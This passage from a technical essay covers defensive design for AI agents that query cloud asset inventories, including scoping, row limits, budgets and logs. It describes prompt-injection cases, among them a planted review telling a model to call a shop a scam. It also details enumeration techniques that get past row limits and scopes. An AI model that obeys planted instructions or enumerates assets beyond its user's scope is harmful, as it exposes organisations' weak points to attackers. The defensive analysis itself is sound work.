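If the check finds a foreign record, an earlier defence has failed. The program should discard the whole response and alert the operator. It shouldn't tell the model that it removed 291 records, because the engineer could then learn how many buckets the other teams have.

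### Questions that a fixed scope refuses

A fixed scope also blocks legitimate questions. The engineer may want to know whether another team already uses the name `payments-archive`. A network administrator may need to find every machine, in any account, that can reach a database. Typed filters block more questions, even within one account. For example, a form that requires every condition to hold can't express "buckets that are in production or have no label".

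GROUND's results suggest another drawback, which depends on the model. On the 40 harder questions, GPT-5.2 produced a working query for 68% of the answerable ones with GROUND, compared with 87% in the simpler set-ups. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 95% to 63%, while Opus 4.8 improved from 95% to 100%. Sasidharan Pillai attributes Llama's difficulties partly to the long set of rules in its prompt. With Opus on the main test, GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the simplest set-up, and the average response time rose from 6.1 to 7.8 seconds. A scope set in code doesn't need a long prompt, so this drawback comes mostly from GROUND's other rules and definitions.

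The case for free-form queries is that nobody can predict every useful question. HeimdaLLM points out that developers spend long hours building forms and interfaces for databases, and that a model able to write SQL could replace some of this work. The argument is most persuasive during a security incident. An investigator who has found one compromised machine needs to follow its connections and can't wait for a developer to add a field to a form.

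However, a fixed scope still allows free-form queries. A rewriter or a separate copy of the data lets the model run complicated queries over the engineer's 120 assets. She loses only access to the other 39 accounts, which the organisation can authorise separately. If a question needs another account, the agent can ask for access, and the program can pass the request to someone with authority over that account. After approval, the program adds the account to her session for an hour and runs the query again. The model can't approve its own request. An investigator's session could cover all 40 accounts from the start, because the work is meant to cover them all.

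Some cross-account questions need only a small, dedicated tool. For example, a tool that checks whether a name is taken could search the whole organisation but return only "taken" or "available". Someone could still discover names by guessing thousands of them, so the tool needs a limit on the number of checks.

Separate approval takes time, and people who receive many requests tend to approve them without much thought. The model's explanation of a request may also repeat planted text that makes a wide search sound routine. The approval screen should therefore show the requested accounts and the number of assets in them, both calculated by code.

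## How questions about security controls reveal assets across the whole organisation

A correct answer to a question about security controls can do more harm than a badly written query. Suppose the engineer asks which buckets fail the public-access control, and her agent's tool searches the whole organisation by default. The model writes a valid query, without any injection. The inventory returns 18 buckets, of which two are hers and the other 16 are publicly readable buckets that belong to other teams.

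A control query returns every asset with a particular weakness, whereas an ordinary lookup returns details of assets the person already has in mind. The earlier bucket query with no account condition leaked 291 names, but 275 of those buckets pass the public-access control, and nobody can tell from the names alone which ones fail. The control query leaks only 16 names, but all of them belong to buckets that fail the control, so its leak is more serious even though it exposes fewer assets.

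### Assets as rows, controls as columns

An organisation's control results form a table with one row for each asset and one column for each control. Here is a small piece of it, with invented buckets:

| Bucket | Public cannot read it | Encrypted | Access logging on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payments-archive` | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| `web-images` | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `hr-records` | Pass | Fail | Pass |
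| `build-cache` | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If the invented organisation has 200 controls, the full table has up to 4,200 × 200 = 840,000 cells. The real number is lower because most controls apply to only some types of asset; the public-access control, for example, has results for only the 300 buckets. The engineer is entitled to see 120 rows, or at most 24,000 cells, which is less than 3% of the table.

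A query about a security control returns results for that control across the organisation's assets, while an asset lookup returns results for only one asset. Security products usually offer both. According to Google Cloud, users of Security Command Center, Google's service for finding security problems, can filter results by type of problem or by asset.

| | One column | One row |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Every asset on which one technique may work | Several possible ways into one chosen asset |
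| Defender | Every team that has to fix the same fault | Everything the asset's owner has to fix |

The column saves an attacker a lot of searching. Suppose the attacker has the names of all 300 buckets and tests them in random order. On average, it takes about 16 tests (301/19) to find the first of the 18 public buckets and about 285 to find them all. Each test may also leave a log entry, while one control query returns the whole list. The saving is greater for faults that nobody can test from outside, such as a database with no backups or an administrator's account with no second sign-in step.

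An attacker may need only one failing asset from the column, so a list with half its entries missing is still useful. A defender working from the same list will leave half the faults in place and may think the work is finished.

### Control queries in current products

When AWS (2023) announced its plain-English query feature, one of its two sample prompts was "show me all non-compliant S3 buckets in my organization". (S3 is Amazon's storage service, and AWS Config calls its automated controls rules.) In a support article, AWS gives a query for assets that fail a named rule. With a public-access rule in place of the original tagging rule, and fewer columns, it looks like this:

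```
SELECT configuration.targetResourceId, configuration.configRuleList
WHERE configuration.complianceType = 'NON_COMPLIANT'
  AND configuration.configRuleList.configRuleName = 's3-bucket-public-read-prohibited'
```

This query returns the 18 failing buckets when run over an aggregator for all 40 accounts. It probably also returns some buckets that pass this rule but fail another, because AWS Config checks each condition separately. The second selected field holds each asset's results for every rule on that asset's list, so a query that finds assets by one rule also returns their results for the others.

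Another query in the article lists virtual machines with public addresses and returns each one's account number, identifier, public name and address. It has the same effect as a control query for "has no public address", though it doesn't mention any rule. A program that requires approval only for queries containing the word "compliance" would allow it without approval.

Google's inventory has a method called `AnalyzeOrgPolicyGovernedAssets`, which lists the assets that a given organisation policy governs. These policies set limits such as "no bucket may be public" or "no database may have a public address". Google Cloud requires the scope to be a whole organisation, and the caller needs permission at that level. A team therefore can't restrict the method to one account through its scope argument. The only way to narrow the results is an optional filter such as this:

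```
governed_resource.project="projects/12345678"
```

A model that writes that filter can omit or change it in all the ways described earlier. A tool that offers this method should add the project in code. Google's own MCP server for the inventory doesn't include the method among its four tools, so a team would have to build such a tool itself.

The method lets a caller filter for assets on which the policy is not enforced. A bucket on that list isn't necessarily public, but this policy doesn't prevent someone from making it public. An attacker who can change settings would still find the list useful.

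On Azure, a query about a security control can list assets across the whole organisation, because Resource Graph has a wide default scope and lets callers query `SecurityResources`, a table of security records. A query that names a management group (a set of subscriptions) can cover up to 10,000 subscriptions, so the management group argument needs a check too.

Some posture tools, which look for insecure settings and list the assets that have them, now come as MCP servers. Google's *Security Command Center (SCC) MCP Server* documents a tool that returns a project's most serious active findings (records of individual security problems). Its sample output lists a bucket under `PUBLIC_BUCKET_ACL` and a firewall under `OPEN_FIREWALL`, each with a score for how exposed it is to attack. The tool requires a project ID, so a single call can't cover the organisation. But if an administrator has granted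 the agent's role on the whole organisation, the model can call the tool once for each of the 40 projects, which returns up to 800 serious findings at the default of 20 per call.

AWS Labs' *AWS Well-Architected Security Assessment Tool MCP Server* describes tools that list security findings and non-compliant resources. In one sample prompt, the user asks the agent to monitor which resources don't meet the organisation's security standards. AWS Labs recommends a dedicated role with read-only access to as few resources as possible, and a permission boundary that limits what the role can do.

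### What security analysts ask

Security teams can't simply give up these questions, because much of their work depends on them. Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, tested three systems on 28 investigation tasks in a company's live AWS environment with several accounts. An agent proposed tasks based on what was in the environment, and a security practitioner removed any that seemed artificial or unlike an analyst's work. Four of the remaining tasks concern failed controls. Many of the others also need a complete set of assets, such as "Which IAM roles can read my S3 buckets?" (IAM is Amazon's system of identities and permissions.)

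One of the three systems was the Sola Security Brain, which organises a company's security data in advance and lets a model query it. The other two were coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which explored the same environment through Amazon's command-line tool. All three had read-only access.

The researchers had no complete list of correct answers, so they scored each system against what all three had found. For each task, a model broke the answers into individual claims, merged them into one pool and gave each claim c a weight w(c) for its importance to security. A system's coverage is then:

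```
coverage = Σ w(c) · f(c) · g(c)  /  Σ w(c)
```

Here g(c) is 1 if the system's answer contains the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and f(c) is a score from 0 to 1 for how faithfully the claim identifies a real object. These are the results for the four control tasks:

| Question | Sola | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Which resources fail public-access controls, by control? | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
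| Rank my resources by number of failing controls | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Which of my S3 buckets are publicly accessible? | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Which resources fail encryption-at-rest? | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.345 | 0.245 |

The score measures weighted claims pooled from all three answers, so Codex's 0.08 doesn't mean that it found 8% of the public buckets. A system can also score high without finding everything, because the pool excludes any fault that all three missed. Goldberg and colleagues work for Sola Security, which makes the leading system. They acknowledge that a coding agent with security instructions and suitable MCP servers would be a stronger competitor.

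Of the four tasks, Sola came last only on the ranking task, which requires the number of failures in every row. Sola had no such totals prepared. The prepared data helped most on the question about public buckets, which requires a single column.

One of the coding agents' errors shows why a sample isn't enough for a defender. When asked which roles could read the buckets, Claude Code sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets and reported that no bucket policies existed. It disclosed the sample size only in a separate list of caveats. Sola found 65 buckets whose policies grant read access to anyone, though other settings may block some of those grants. A random sample of 40 would include at least one of the 65 about 41% of the time, so a search that badly misleads an analyst could still give an attacker a bucket to try.

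The study measures how much the systems found, not whether they leaked anything, because no user in it had narrower rights than the agent. If an analyst asks "Which of my S3 buckets are publicly accessible?", the answer should cover the whole organisation, but if the engineer asks, it should cover only nine buckets.

### Bulk listing, repeated queries and existence tests

Someone who wants more than a single column of the table can enumerate it by listing assets in bulk, repeating a query over many controls, or testing whether particular assets exist.

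Bulk listing takes the fewest queries. If the model drops the rule name from the AWS query above, the remaining condition matches every asset that fails any rule, and each record includes the asset's full list of results. Bulk listing is also the easiest kind of enumeration to notice, because the response is large, and a cap on returned rows affects it most directly.

An attacker could instead get many small responses by asking about public buckets, then unencrypted disks, then old passwords, covering all 200 columns in 200 queries. Reading the same results one asset at a time would take 4,200 lookups. Each query resembles an ordinary audit question, so a reviewer who sees only one has little reason to object. The attacker doesn't need to plan the series either, since an agent could plan its own queries from a single goal in the reconstruction attacks that Wang and colleagues tested.

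The same pattern is normal for a security team. *AI-Powered Multi-Region AWS Security Assessment* (Jamison, 2026), a prompt in AWS's library for startups, instructs an agent to check all of Amazon's 33 or more regions for vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. A monitor that blocks every long series of control queries would block this assessment too. It could instead count how many different controls and accounts each user has queried and compare the totals with what that user's job requires.

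Time and money are unlikely to stop anyone from enumerating assets this way. In the study by Goldberg and colleagues, Claude Code took an average of 172 seconds and about $0.58 in model input and output per task. At that rate, 200 questions would take less than ten hours and cost about $117. A plain control query on a ready-made inventory should take far less work than those tasks.

Existence testing reveals whether a named asset exists without returning its record. Suppose the engineer asks about a bucket called `merger-northgate`. If the agent replies that she isn't permitted to see it, she learns that the bucket exists and can guess that her employer is planning a merger. If the agent replies that it found nothing, she can try another name. Where an application creates one bucket per customer, this method can also reveal who the customers are.

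This leak needs two replies that differ, and the program around the model is a likely place for the difference to arise:

| How the request runs | The asset exists but is off limits | The asset doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Azure query that includes a subscription the caller can read | No record | No record |
| Google search on a scope the caller may not search | Request rejected | Request rejected |
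| Agent that searches everything, then checks the user's rights | "Not permitted" | "None found" |

In the first two rows, the inventory gives the same response whether or not the asset exists. In the last row, the agent creates a leak that the inventory had avoided.

Other methods may behave differently. When a caller asks for an asset's history, Google Cloud returns an `INVALID_ARGUMENT` error if the asset doesn't exist. If it returns a different error for an asset that exists but is off limits, a caller can use the difference to learn which names are real. An operator can check for this by using a restricted identity to request the history of a nonexistent asset and of one that identity can't access.

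Guessing gets much faster if the tool also accepts the beginning of a name. Bucket names consist mostly of lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, which gives 37 possibilities for each character. Guessing `payments-archive` one character at a time therefore takes at most 16 × 37 = 592 questions. AWS Config requires at least three characters for wildcards, but someone can meet that minimum by starting with a likely prefix such as "pay".

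A single question can test both whether an asset exists and whether it fails a control, as in "Does `payments-archive` fail the public-access control?" Even a reply of "not permitted" reveals that the asset exists. Agents that return counts can also reveal individual results through the totals.

### Joining weaknesses with access and exposure

A failed control doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the asset or gain anything from it. Suppose 60 machines in the invented organisation lack an important security update. Twelve of them have public addresses, and three of those run under an identity that can read payroll records. Someone who joins the control results with network settings and access policies can narrow the 60 targets to those three, which a security team would also repair first if it had time for only three.

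Some products do this work in advance. AWS's *MCP App (Preview)* describes a server that connects an agent to Security Hub, Amazon's service for collecting security findings. Each "exposure finding" combines a resource's vulnerabilities, insecure settings, network reachability and links to sensitive data. The agent calls a tool that lists the most urgent exposures, and can then request the attack path for any of them, which is the series of network hops from the edge of AWS to the asset. The tools can't change anything, but their output contains much of what an intruder would otherwise have to work out.

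On Azure, a query can join security records with a table of access assignments. An option adds assignments from the levels above a subscription. A question about one subscription can then return the names of people or programs with access to many others, so the code that sets the subscription should also set this option.

AWS Config's lack of `JOIN` gives little protection against an agent, because the model can run one query for failing machines and another for public addresses, then compare the identifiers in its context. Current systems don't always do this well. On the questions "Which internet-facing workloads can reach my secrets?" and "Which exposed resources can reach sensitive data?", no system in the study by Goldberg and colleagues had coverage above 0.53. But the study measured completeness, and an attacker could do a lot with one correct path.

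An inventory's permissions apply to each type of record separately, so they don't reflect that records can be more sensitive when combined. An operator who lets an agent read both control results and access policies has in effect approved every join between them. If the agent's job is to tell teams which settings to fix, the operator can withhold the access policies.

### What an agent adds to an insider's access

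A sceptic could object that an insider with access to the inventory can already do all this. Intruders with stolen passwords have also used such tools for years. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cloud Service Dashboard* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes how intruders can use a security dashboard to view assets and potential risks. It adds that the group Scattered Spider used an AWS inventory to choose targets inside a network it had already entered.

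The objection is correct for anyone whose own rights cover the whole organisation. An auditor who can read all 40 accounts gains some convenience from an agent but no new information. An organisation may also decide to show every engineer every failed control, hoping that the visibility gets faults fixed sooner. The intended scope would then include all 4,200 assets, and the answer to the engineer's question about public buckets would not be a leak.

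It fails for the engineer, whose agent acts as a confused deputy and runs an organisation-wide query that she could not run herself.

An agent could also run a control query for an outsider, as in the untested version of the log attack that Tenable described. An attacker could send the same planted text to many companies and wait for an employee at one of them to ask about a log entry. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the underlying flaw as a medium risk and records that Google reported a fix in March 2025. A leaked list of every public asset could do more harm than the phishing link in the demonstration.

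A skilled insider can type a query about a security control in a minute, so an agent's speed makes less difference than it first appears to. An agent mainly helps people who don't know the query language, and it makes long series of queries and joins less tedious. Speed matters more once an attacker has the list of assets. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in a deliberately vulnerable test environment that AI agents can rapidly exploit well-known misconfigurations.

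### Limits on organisation-wide control queries

MITRE ATT&CK recommends letting users view only the resources they need. An agent can apply this to control queries by searching only one cloud account unless someone has authorised a wider search. The program should take that account from the user's session, as with any other query. Most engineers would notice little difference, because they can repair only their own assets.

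Security analysts do need wider queries, and an operator can require a stated purpose or an approval for them. Apparently no one has published a test of either measure on an inventory agent, so the case for both measures is based only on reasoning.

A stated purpose is weak protection by itself. The engineer can type "quarterly audit", and a model that follows planted text can write an equally plausible reason. The purpose is more useful if it must refer to something outside the conversation, such as an open ticket assigned to the person asking. A stated purpose also gives an investigator something to check later, which may discourage people who don't want to leave a false statement in a log.

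An approval should specify what the program may run, because "approved for security work" could cover all 840,000 cells. A narrower approval might look like this:

```
requester:  bucket repair team
controls:   public access to buckets
accounts:   all 40
fields:     asset name, account, owner
expires:    18:00 today
```

The program compares each query with this record and rejects any that ask about a second control or request access policies, even if the accounts are the same. This prevents someone from using permission for one column to read the others. Approving every query separately would be unworkable for analysts who ask such questions all day, so they could have a standing approval for routine controls and need a separate one for joins with access policies.

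Some requests for the full list are unnecessary. If the aim is to get the 18 public buckets fixed, a scheduled program can run the control query and send each team only its own failing buckets. The engineer would receive two names, and only the security team would need all 18.

Users cannot test whether an asset exists if the agent gives the same refusal either way. The simplest way to ensure this is to apply the user's scope before searching, so that the search returns nothing about other teams' assets to the program or the model. The agent can then reply "No matching bucket in account 111122223333", which is accurate whether or not another team has a bucket of that name.

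The drawback is that an honest user can't tell a misspelt name from missing access. The agent can offer a link to request access, as long as the link appears every time. If it appears only for assets that exist, or if the request form rejects names that match no asset, a user can still test names to find out which assets exist.

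## What a row limit prevents and what it misses

An operator can also limit how many records an agent receives, regardless of the query. Suppose the engineer's agent can receive at most 50 asset records per call. The next table shows how many of those records belong to other teams, assuming the 50 are a random sample of the matches.

| Query | Other teams' assets, no limit | Other teams' assets, 50-row limit |
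|---|---:|---:|
| Buckets, with no account condition | 291 | about 49 |
| Filter with misplaced brackets | 1,420 | about 47 |
| Empty query over the whole organisation | 4,080 | about 49 |
| Buckets that fail the public-access control | 16 | 16 |

The limit greatly reduces the first three leaks. It also reduces the number of planted descriptions that a wide query can bring into the model's context. But the most damaging answer, the list of public buckets, has only 18 entries and still fits in one response.

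Lowering the limit doesn't slow the leak much, and it slows the engineer's ordinary work more. At ten rows per call, the agent needs two calls to list the 18 public buckets and twelve to list the 120 assets in her own account.

### Where a limit can sit

A model can write a row limit into its own query, such as `take 50` in KQL. This prevents some accidents, but a manipulated model can leave the limit out. A limit constrains a manipulated model only if the limit is set outside the model's control.

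The tool itself can limit how many rows a query returns. *BigQuery Source*, a page in the documentation for Google's MCP Toolbox, describes such a limit, which is 50 by default. The operator sets it in a configuration file that the model doesn't fill in. But Google Cloud also documents a BigQuery MCP tool that takes `max_results` and a page token as arguments, so the model chooses how many rows to read and whether to continue. Both tools query databases, though an inventory tool could use either design. The inventory tool by hardik-id has no field for a row limit, and it lists all resources if the model supplies no query.

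Inventory services have their own limits, which can work together with the tool's. On Azure, both the query and the request can set a limit, and the stricter one applies, according to Microsoft's *Working with large Azure resource data sets*. A tool that always sets the request's limit to 50 therefore gives the model at most 50 rows, even if the model writes `take 5000`. AWS Config's query syntax has no limit clause, so the tool's code can set the limit in the request without editing the model's query.

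The program around the model may also shorten a long result after the inventory returns it. This saves space in the context but may not restrict what the agent can read. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark for agents, the program cuts tool results at 100,000 characters but lets the agent search and page through the stored original. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a similar option, in which the program saves a large result to a file and gives the model a preview and the file's location. It warns that secrets in the saved output remain unredacted. If the engineer's agent can open such a file, it can read all 4,200 records even when the preview shows only 50.

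Each of these limits applies to a single call or result. To restrict a series of calls, the program has to keep a count across the session or longer.

### Page sizes in the three services

The three inventory services divide long results into pages. The response includes a token, and the caller sends it back to get the next page. These are the documented sizes, with the number of calls needed to list the invented organisation's 4,200 assets at the largest size:

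| Method | Default page | Largest page | Calls for 4,200 assets | Sign that more records exist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Google search | Google chooses | 500 | 9 | Page token |
| Google asset list | 100 | 1,000 | 5 | Page token |
| Google SQL query | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | Page token and total |
| AWS Config query over an aggregator | 25 | 100 | 42 | Page token |
| Azure Resource Graph query | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | Page token, total and truncation flag |

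Google also limits SQL responses to 10 MB, which can make a page shorter. Google Cloud's method for listing the assets an organisation policy governs returns at most 200 records per page, which is still more than enough for 18 buckets.

None of these page sizes limits how many records a caller can read in total. Microsoft describes its 1,000-record default as protection against accidentally returning large data sets, which is a different aim from keeping records secret.

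A 50-row limit raises the minimum to 84 calls (4,200 / 50), which a program can easily make. Microsoft's *Guidance for throttled requests in Azure Resource Graph* gives an example quota of 15 queries per user every five seconds. At that rate, a caller could send all 84 queries in under half a minute, though the model would probably take longer than that to write them.

### Dividing a query and packing its rows

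A tool can withhold the page token from the model, so that each query returns only its first 50 records. But the model can still use filters to split its search of the organisation into narrower queries, for example one for each combination of account and asset type.

For customers who need complete results, Microsoft recommends a more systematic method on Azure. A hash function turns each asset's identifier into a number, and the remainder after division assigns the asset to a group. This query requests the first of 140 groups:

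```
Resources
| where hash(tolower(id)) % 140 == 0
```

With 84 groups, the average group would have 50 assets, and many would exceed the limit. With 140 groups, the average is 30, and if the hash spreads the assets evenly, there is about a 96% chance that every group fits within the limit. The caller needs 140 queries instead of 84, but can send them in parallel and doesn't need a page token.

A row can also contain more than one asset. Microsoft's documentation includes a query of this form for collecting identifiers:

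```
Resources
| where type =~ 'microsoft.storage/storageaccounts'
| summarize make_set(id)
```

The last line packs every matching identifier into a single row, so a 50-row limit has no effect on this query. Without the `where` line, that row would hold the identifiers of all 4,200 assets. At roughly 200 characters each, they would take up less than 1 MB, well below Microsoft's stated response limit of 16 MB.

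AWS Config has a milder version of the problem. If the request doesn't specify a limit, AWS returns 25 rows per page for an ordinary query but 500 for one that groups or counts records. The model can therefore group buckets by name:

```
SELECT resourceName, COUNT(*) WHERE resourceType = 'AWS::S3::Bucket' GROUP BY resourceName
```

Each bucket name forms its own group, so all 300 names arrive on one page. The tool can prevent this by always sending a limit, which AWS caps at 100. For Azure, the program should count the asset identifiers in a response instead of its rows, and reject functions that pack many records into one row.

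### Budgets for assets, accounts and controls

A session budget limits the total over many calls. The program keeps a list of the assets it has already passed to the model and rejects any response that would take the list past, say, 200 different assets. Paging and divided queries both count toward the same budget, so a session can expose at most 200 of the organisation's 4,200 assets, or 4.8%. Each asset counts only once, so the engineer can return to her own assets as often as she likes.

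However, 200 assets are enough for a very damaging list. The 18 public buckets and the 60 machines that lack a security update use up 78, leaving room for 122 more. The program should therefore also count accounts and controls. The limits here are invented examples for someone whose work involves two accounts:

| What the program counts | Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---:|---|---|
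| Different assets | 200 | Listing the whole organisation | All 18 public buckets |
| Different accounts | 2 | Any answer that covers three or more accounts | Every failed control in one other team's account |
| Different controls | 10 | Reading all 200 columns of control results | One control across the whole organisation |
| Queries | 100 | Long series of guesses at asset names | A few well-chosen guesses |

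Together, these limits prevent much more than any one does alone. If the 18 public buckets are in twelve accounts, the account limit blocks the list even though it is short. The query limit is necessary because guessing asset names uses none of the asset budget, but could take 592 questions for `payments-archive`.

Limiting the engineer to one account would be no protection if she could choose another team's account, so the program should fix her session to her own, as described earlier. Account budgets are more useful for people who need several accounts but not all 40. A security analyst's work may cover the whole organisation, so budgets for assets and controls have to be large or allow approved exceptions.

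The program has to calculate the counts itself, from the parsed query and the returned records, before it passes the records to the model. It must also update the counts one response at a time. Otherwise, ten simultaneous calls could each be checked against an unused budget and together return ten times the limit.

### Users, sessions and agents

A per-session budget resets when the user opens a new conversation, so at 200 assets per session, a user can list all 4,200 in 21 sessions. With a per-user budget of 200, listing them all would take 21 days if the budget is daily and 21 months if it is monthly, but 200 assets a month would probably be too few for many jobs. If the agent starts helper agents, their calls should count against the same user's budget.

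A budget for the whole agent can help detect an attack spread across many users. Text planted in a popular asset's description might cause a small leak in each of a hundred users' sessions without any user exceeding a personal limit, but the agent's total would show the increase. If the program rejected every request once the agent reached its limit, however, one person could use up the budget and lock everyone else out. It is safer to reject requests at the user's limit and alert a person at the agent's limit. A scheduled agent needs a budget tied to its own identity.

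Azure's own query quota can't replace these budgets, because users who share one agent identity probably share one quota too.

### Logs that show slow enumeration

A patient user can stay within every daily budget. The program can detect this only if it keeps enough information to add up months of small queries. A useful log entry would contain:

```
time, user, session, agent identity
scope argument and full query text
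accounts and controls covered
keyed hash of each returned asset identifier
page number, and whether more records existed
```

A keyed hash is a scrambled value that only someone with the secret key can reproduce. The program can use it to recognise a repeated asset without storing the asset's name. Leaving names out matters because a log of every asset that failed a control would be a list of weak points. The query text may still contain names, so the operator also needs to restrict access to the log.

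The most informative figure is the running total of distinct assets per user. The engineer ordinarily queries the same 120 assets again and again, so her total soon levels off. Someone who collects ten new assets a day stays well below a daily budget of 200, but their total reaches 300 after 30 days and keeps rising. The operator can compute similar totals for accounts and controls and compare each user with people in similar jobs.

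Divided queries are also easy to recognise if the program replaces the values in each query with a placeholder. The 140 hash queries then become one query repeated 140 times.

The program should also record answers that come from a cache. Where people and agents query the same system directly, it helps to distinguish their queries. Google Cloud automatically adds the label `goog-mcp-server: true` to queries that agents run through its BigQuery MCP tool. That label applies to BigQuery jobs, so an operator should check what information the inventory's own log contains.

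### Truncated lists that look complete

A row limit can also cause the agent to answer a legitimate question incorrectly. Suppose a security analyst asks which machines lack an update, and the agent receives only 50 of the 60 that do. If it reports those 50 as the full list, the analyst won't know to patch the other ten.

Recent measurements suggest that agents often don't fetch the rest. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) studied the logs of an MCP server that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers, and found no case of an agent requesting a second page after receiving a shortened result. The finding comes from a single deployment, and they have not confirmed it elsewhere. The logs also cover ordinary work, so they don't show that an agent would ignore a planted instruction to read every page.

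Evidence from coding agents may not apply to long inventory lists, however, because most tool results in coding runs are short. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analysed 600 published runs and found that the median tool result was under 300 tokens for every combination of agent design and model it examined. A list of 50 full asset records would be much longer.

An agent may instead send a narrower query. An inventory tool can encourage this by adding advice to a shortened result, such as to search one account at a time.

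Narrowing a query works for a programmer looking for one file, but an analyst who needs all 60 machines must run narrower queries that together cover the whole original query. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a Linux system's activity. The agent's program cut long results at a fixed number of characters, which affected 3,827 of 11,189 results. Within the cut results, one field near the end reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while another field reached it in 99.3%.

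In a controlled experiment, Sehgal and colleagues found that the cuts made the agent make more tool calls but did not reduce its accuracy. The median number of calls rose from 53 to 68, and the agent named the right process in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them. The faulty process was so active that the agent could identify it from other data. On a larger recording where the evidence appeared only near the end, the agent was right in none of five runs with the cuts and three of six without them. The researchers say it is still unclear how much of this drop in accuracy the cuts caused. An unpatched machine that appears only in the missing part of a list resembles the second case, because nothing else in the agent's context would point to it.

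Saving the full result to a file preserves the data but doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions that required a chemistry simulator. When the agents had to retrieve parts of a long report, they computed the correct value about as often as when the report was in their context, but they gave that value as their answer less often.

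Sort order determines which failures the row limit leaves out. If the 60 machines are sorted by account number, the missing ten belong to the accounts with the highest numbers, and the same teams' failures are omitted every time. Sorting by severity leaves out the least serious failures, which is usually better. Sorting by name lets anyone who can name an asset push it towards the end of the list, for instance by starting the name with `zz`.

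Microsoft warns that unsorted results on Azure are random and not repeatable, so two audits of the same machines could disagree even if nothing has changed. Randomness also weakens the limit as a protection. If each run returned a new random 50 of the 60 machines, the chance of three runs all missing a given machine would be 1 in 216, so someone could recover almost the whole list by repeating the query.

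Even a program that reads every page can miss records. If it sorts virtual machines by location, Azure may order machines in the same location differently for each page, so one machine can appear twice and another not at all. Microsoft recommends adding the unique identifier to the sort order. The program can still miss a record if someone deletes a machine it has already read before it requests the next page, because every later record moves up one place and the program skips the first record of that page.

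### Totals and truncation flags

To avoid these errors, every limited answer needs a total or a flag showing whether records are missing. Azure supplies both. Google's search and AWS Config supply only a page token, so a tool that withholds the token also removes the only sign that the list is incomplete. Page length can't replace the token, because Google's search may return fewer records than requested even when more remain. The tool should replace the token with a statement such as "50 records shown, more exist", and the program should display that statement to the user in case the model leaves it out.

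If the model puts a limit such as `take 50` inside an Azure query, the response contains no page token, so the program can't fetch the remaining records. The reported total may also count only those 50 records, so an operator should test it before relying on it. Google's access analysis may return partial results if it runs out of time. The `fully_explored` field indicates whether the analysis is complete.

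An exact total can itself leak information. If the agent tells the engineer that it is showing 2 of 18 public buckets, she learns that other teams have 16. A program that applies her scope before searching gets a total of 2, which she is entitled to know.

A flag reveals less than a total, but it can still expose the total if the program calculates it before removing other teams' records and lets the engineer choose the page size. She can vary the page size to find where the flag switches from "more exist" to "complete". For a total between 0 and 300, nine queries are enough to find the exact number. The program should therefore fix the page size and calculate the flag only from assets within her scope.

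## Returning summaries in place of asset records

An agent can also return a summary instead of a list. If a security analyst asks which buckets are public, the agent can answer "18 of 300 buckets, in 12 accounts", which gives the size of the problem without naming any bucket. Two different designs can produce this answer, but only one keeps the records away from the model.

### Counting in code and summarising with a model

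In the first design, ordinary code runs the control query, counts the results and gives the model only the counts. In the second, the tool returns every row and the model writes a short answer from them. The analyst reads the same sentence in both cases, but in the second design 300 bucket records stay in the model's context for the rest of the session unless the program removes them. If the analyst's next message is "now list them by name", the model can answer without sending another query, so no permission check or row limit applies.

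Planted text can also make the agent reveal the records, because the model reads the two together. The software company Stack Builders (2026) showed that planted text can control a summary. Its agent answered questions about an online shop's database, where one customer review contained an instruction to ignore all other feedback and call the site a scam. When a different user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model followed the instruction.

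Stack Builders then added code that removes sensitive columns, such as salaries and password hashes, before the rows reach the model, and labels the remaining text as untrusted. The next summary was normal and warned that one comment looked like an attack. This was a single demonstration, with no success rates reported. Removing columns is more dependable than labeling because a model can't disclose a value it never received. Labeling helps only if the model acts on the label. The company also masks sensitive values in the finished answer, which hides them from the user but leaves them in the model's context.

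Some designs fall between the two. In one, the model writes a counting query, such as one that ends in `| summarize count()`, and receives no rows. But it still chooses the filter and the grouping, and a query that groups buckets by name returns every name, so the code has to set the grouping as well. In another, a second model with no tools reads the rows and passes a short summary to the agent. This keeps most of the records out of the agent's context, but an instruction planted in a record could still reach the agent in the summary.

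### Errors and omissions in model-written summaries

A model-written summary can also be wrong. *LOOMSUM* (2026) examines summaries of long documents that combine text and tables. In one case, the source supported the statements in the summaries, but they left out four claims about foreign exchange that the reference summary emphasised. In another, based on a bank's annual report, the main fault was often that a summary joined true facts in a way the report didn't support. An agent could make the same error with an inventory. It might correctly report that an account holds payroll records and that one of its buckets is public, then wrongly conclude that the public bucket holds those records. The two cases from the paper don't show how often such errors occur.

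*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) sorts the errors that models made when summarising book-length texts. Averaged over six models, 95% of the factual errors were material that wasn't in the source. The other 5% misrepresented source material, usually by confusing a relation or an entity. These percentages don't measure how often the models made errors, and the texts were prose, not tables. If the pattern holds for security findings, a reviewer should first check that every bucket in the summary exists.

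An attacker may try to make the agent report a wrong total. Wang and colleagues planted false facts and rules in their test data, and counted an attack as successful if the agent's figure came within 10% of the attacker's target. Putting a false rule in a document worked for 80% of payloads against Databricks and 84% against BigQuery, although both products had blocked most attempts to make them break access rules. Putting false facts in places such as description fields and column comments worked for only 24% and 8%, respectively.

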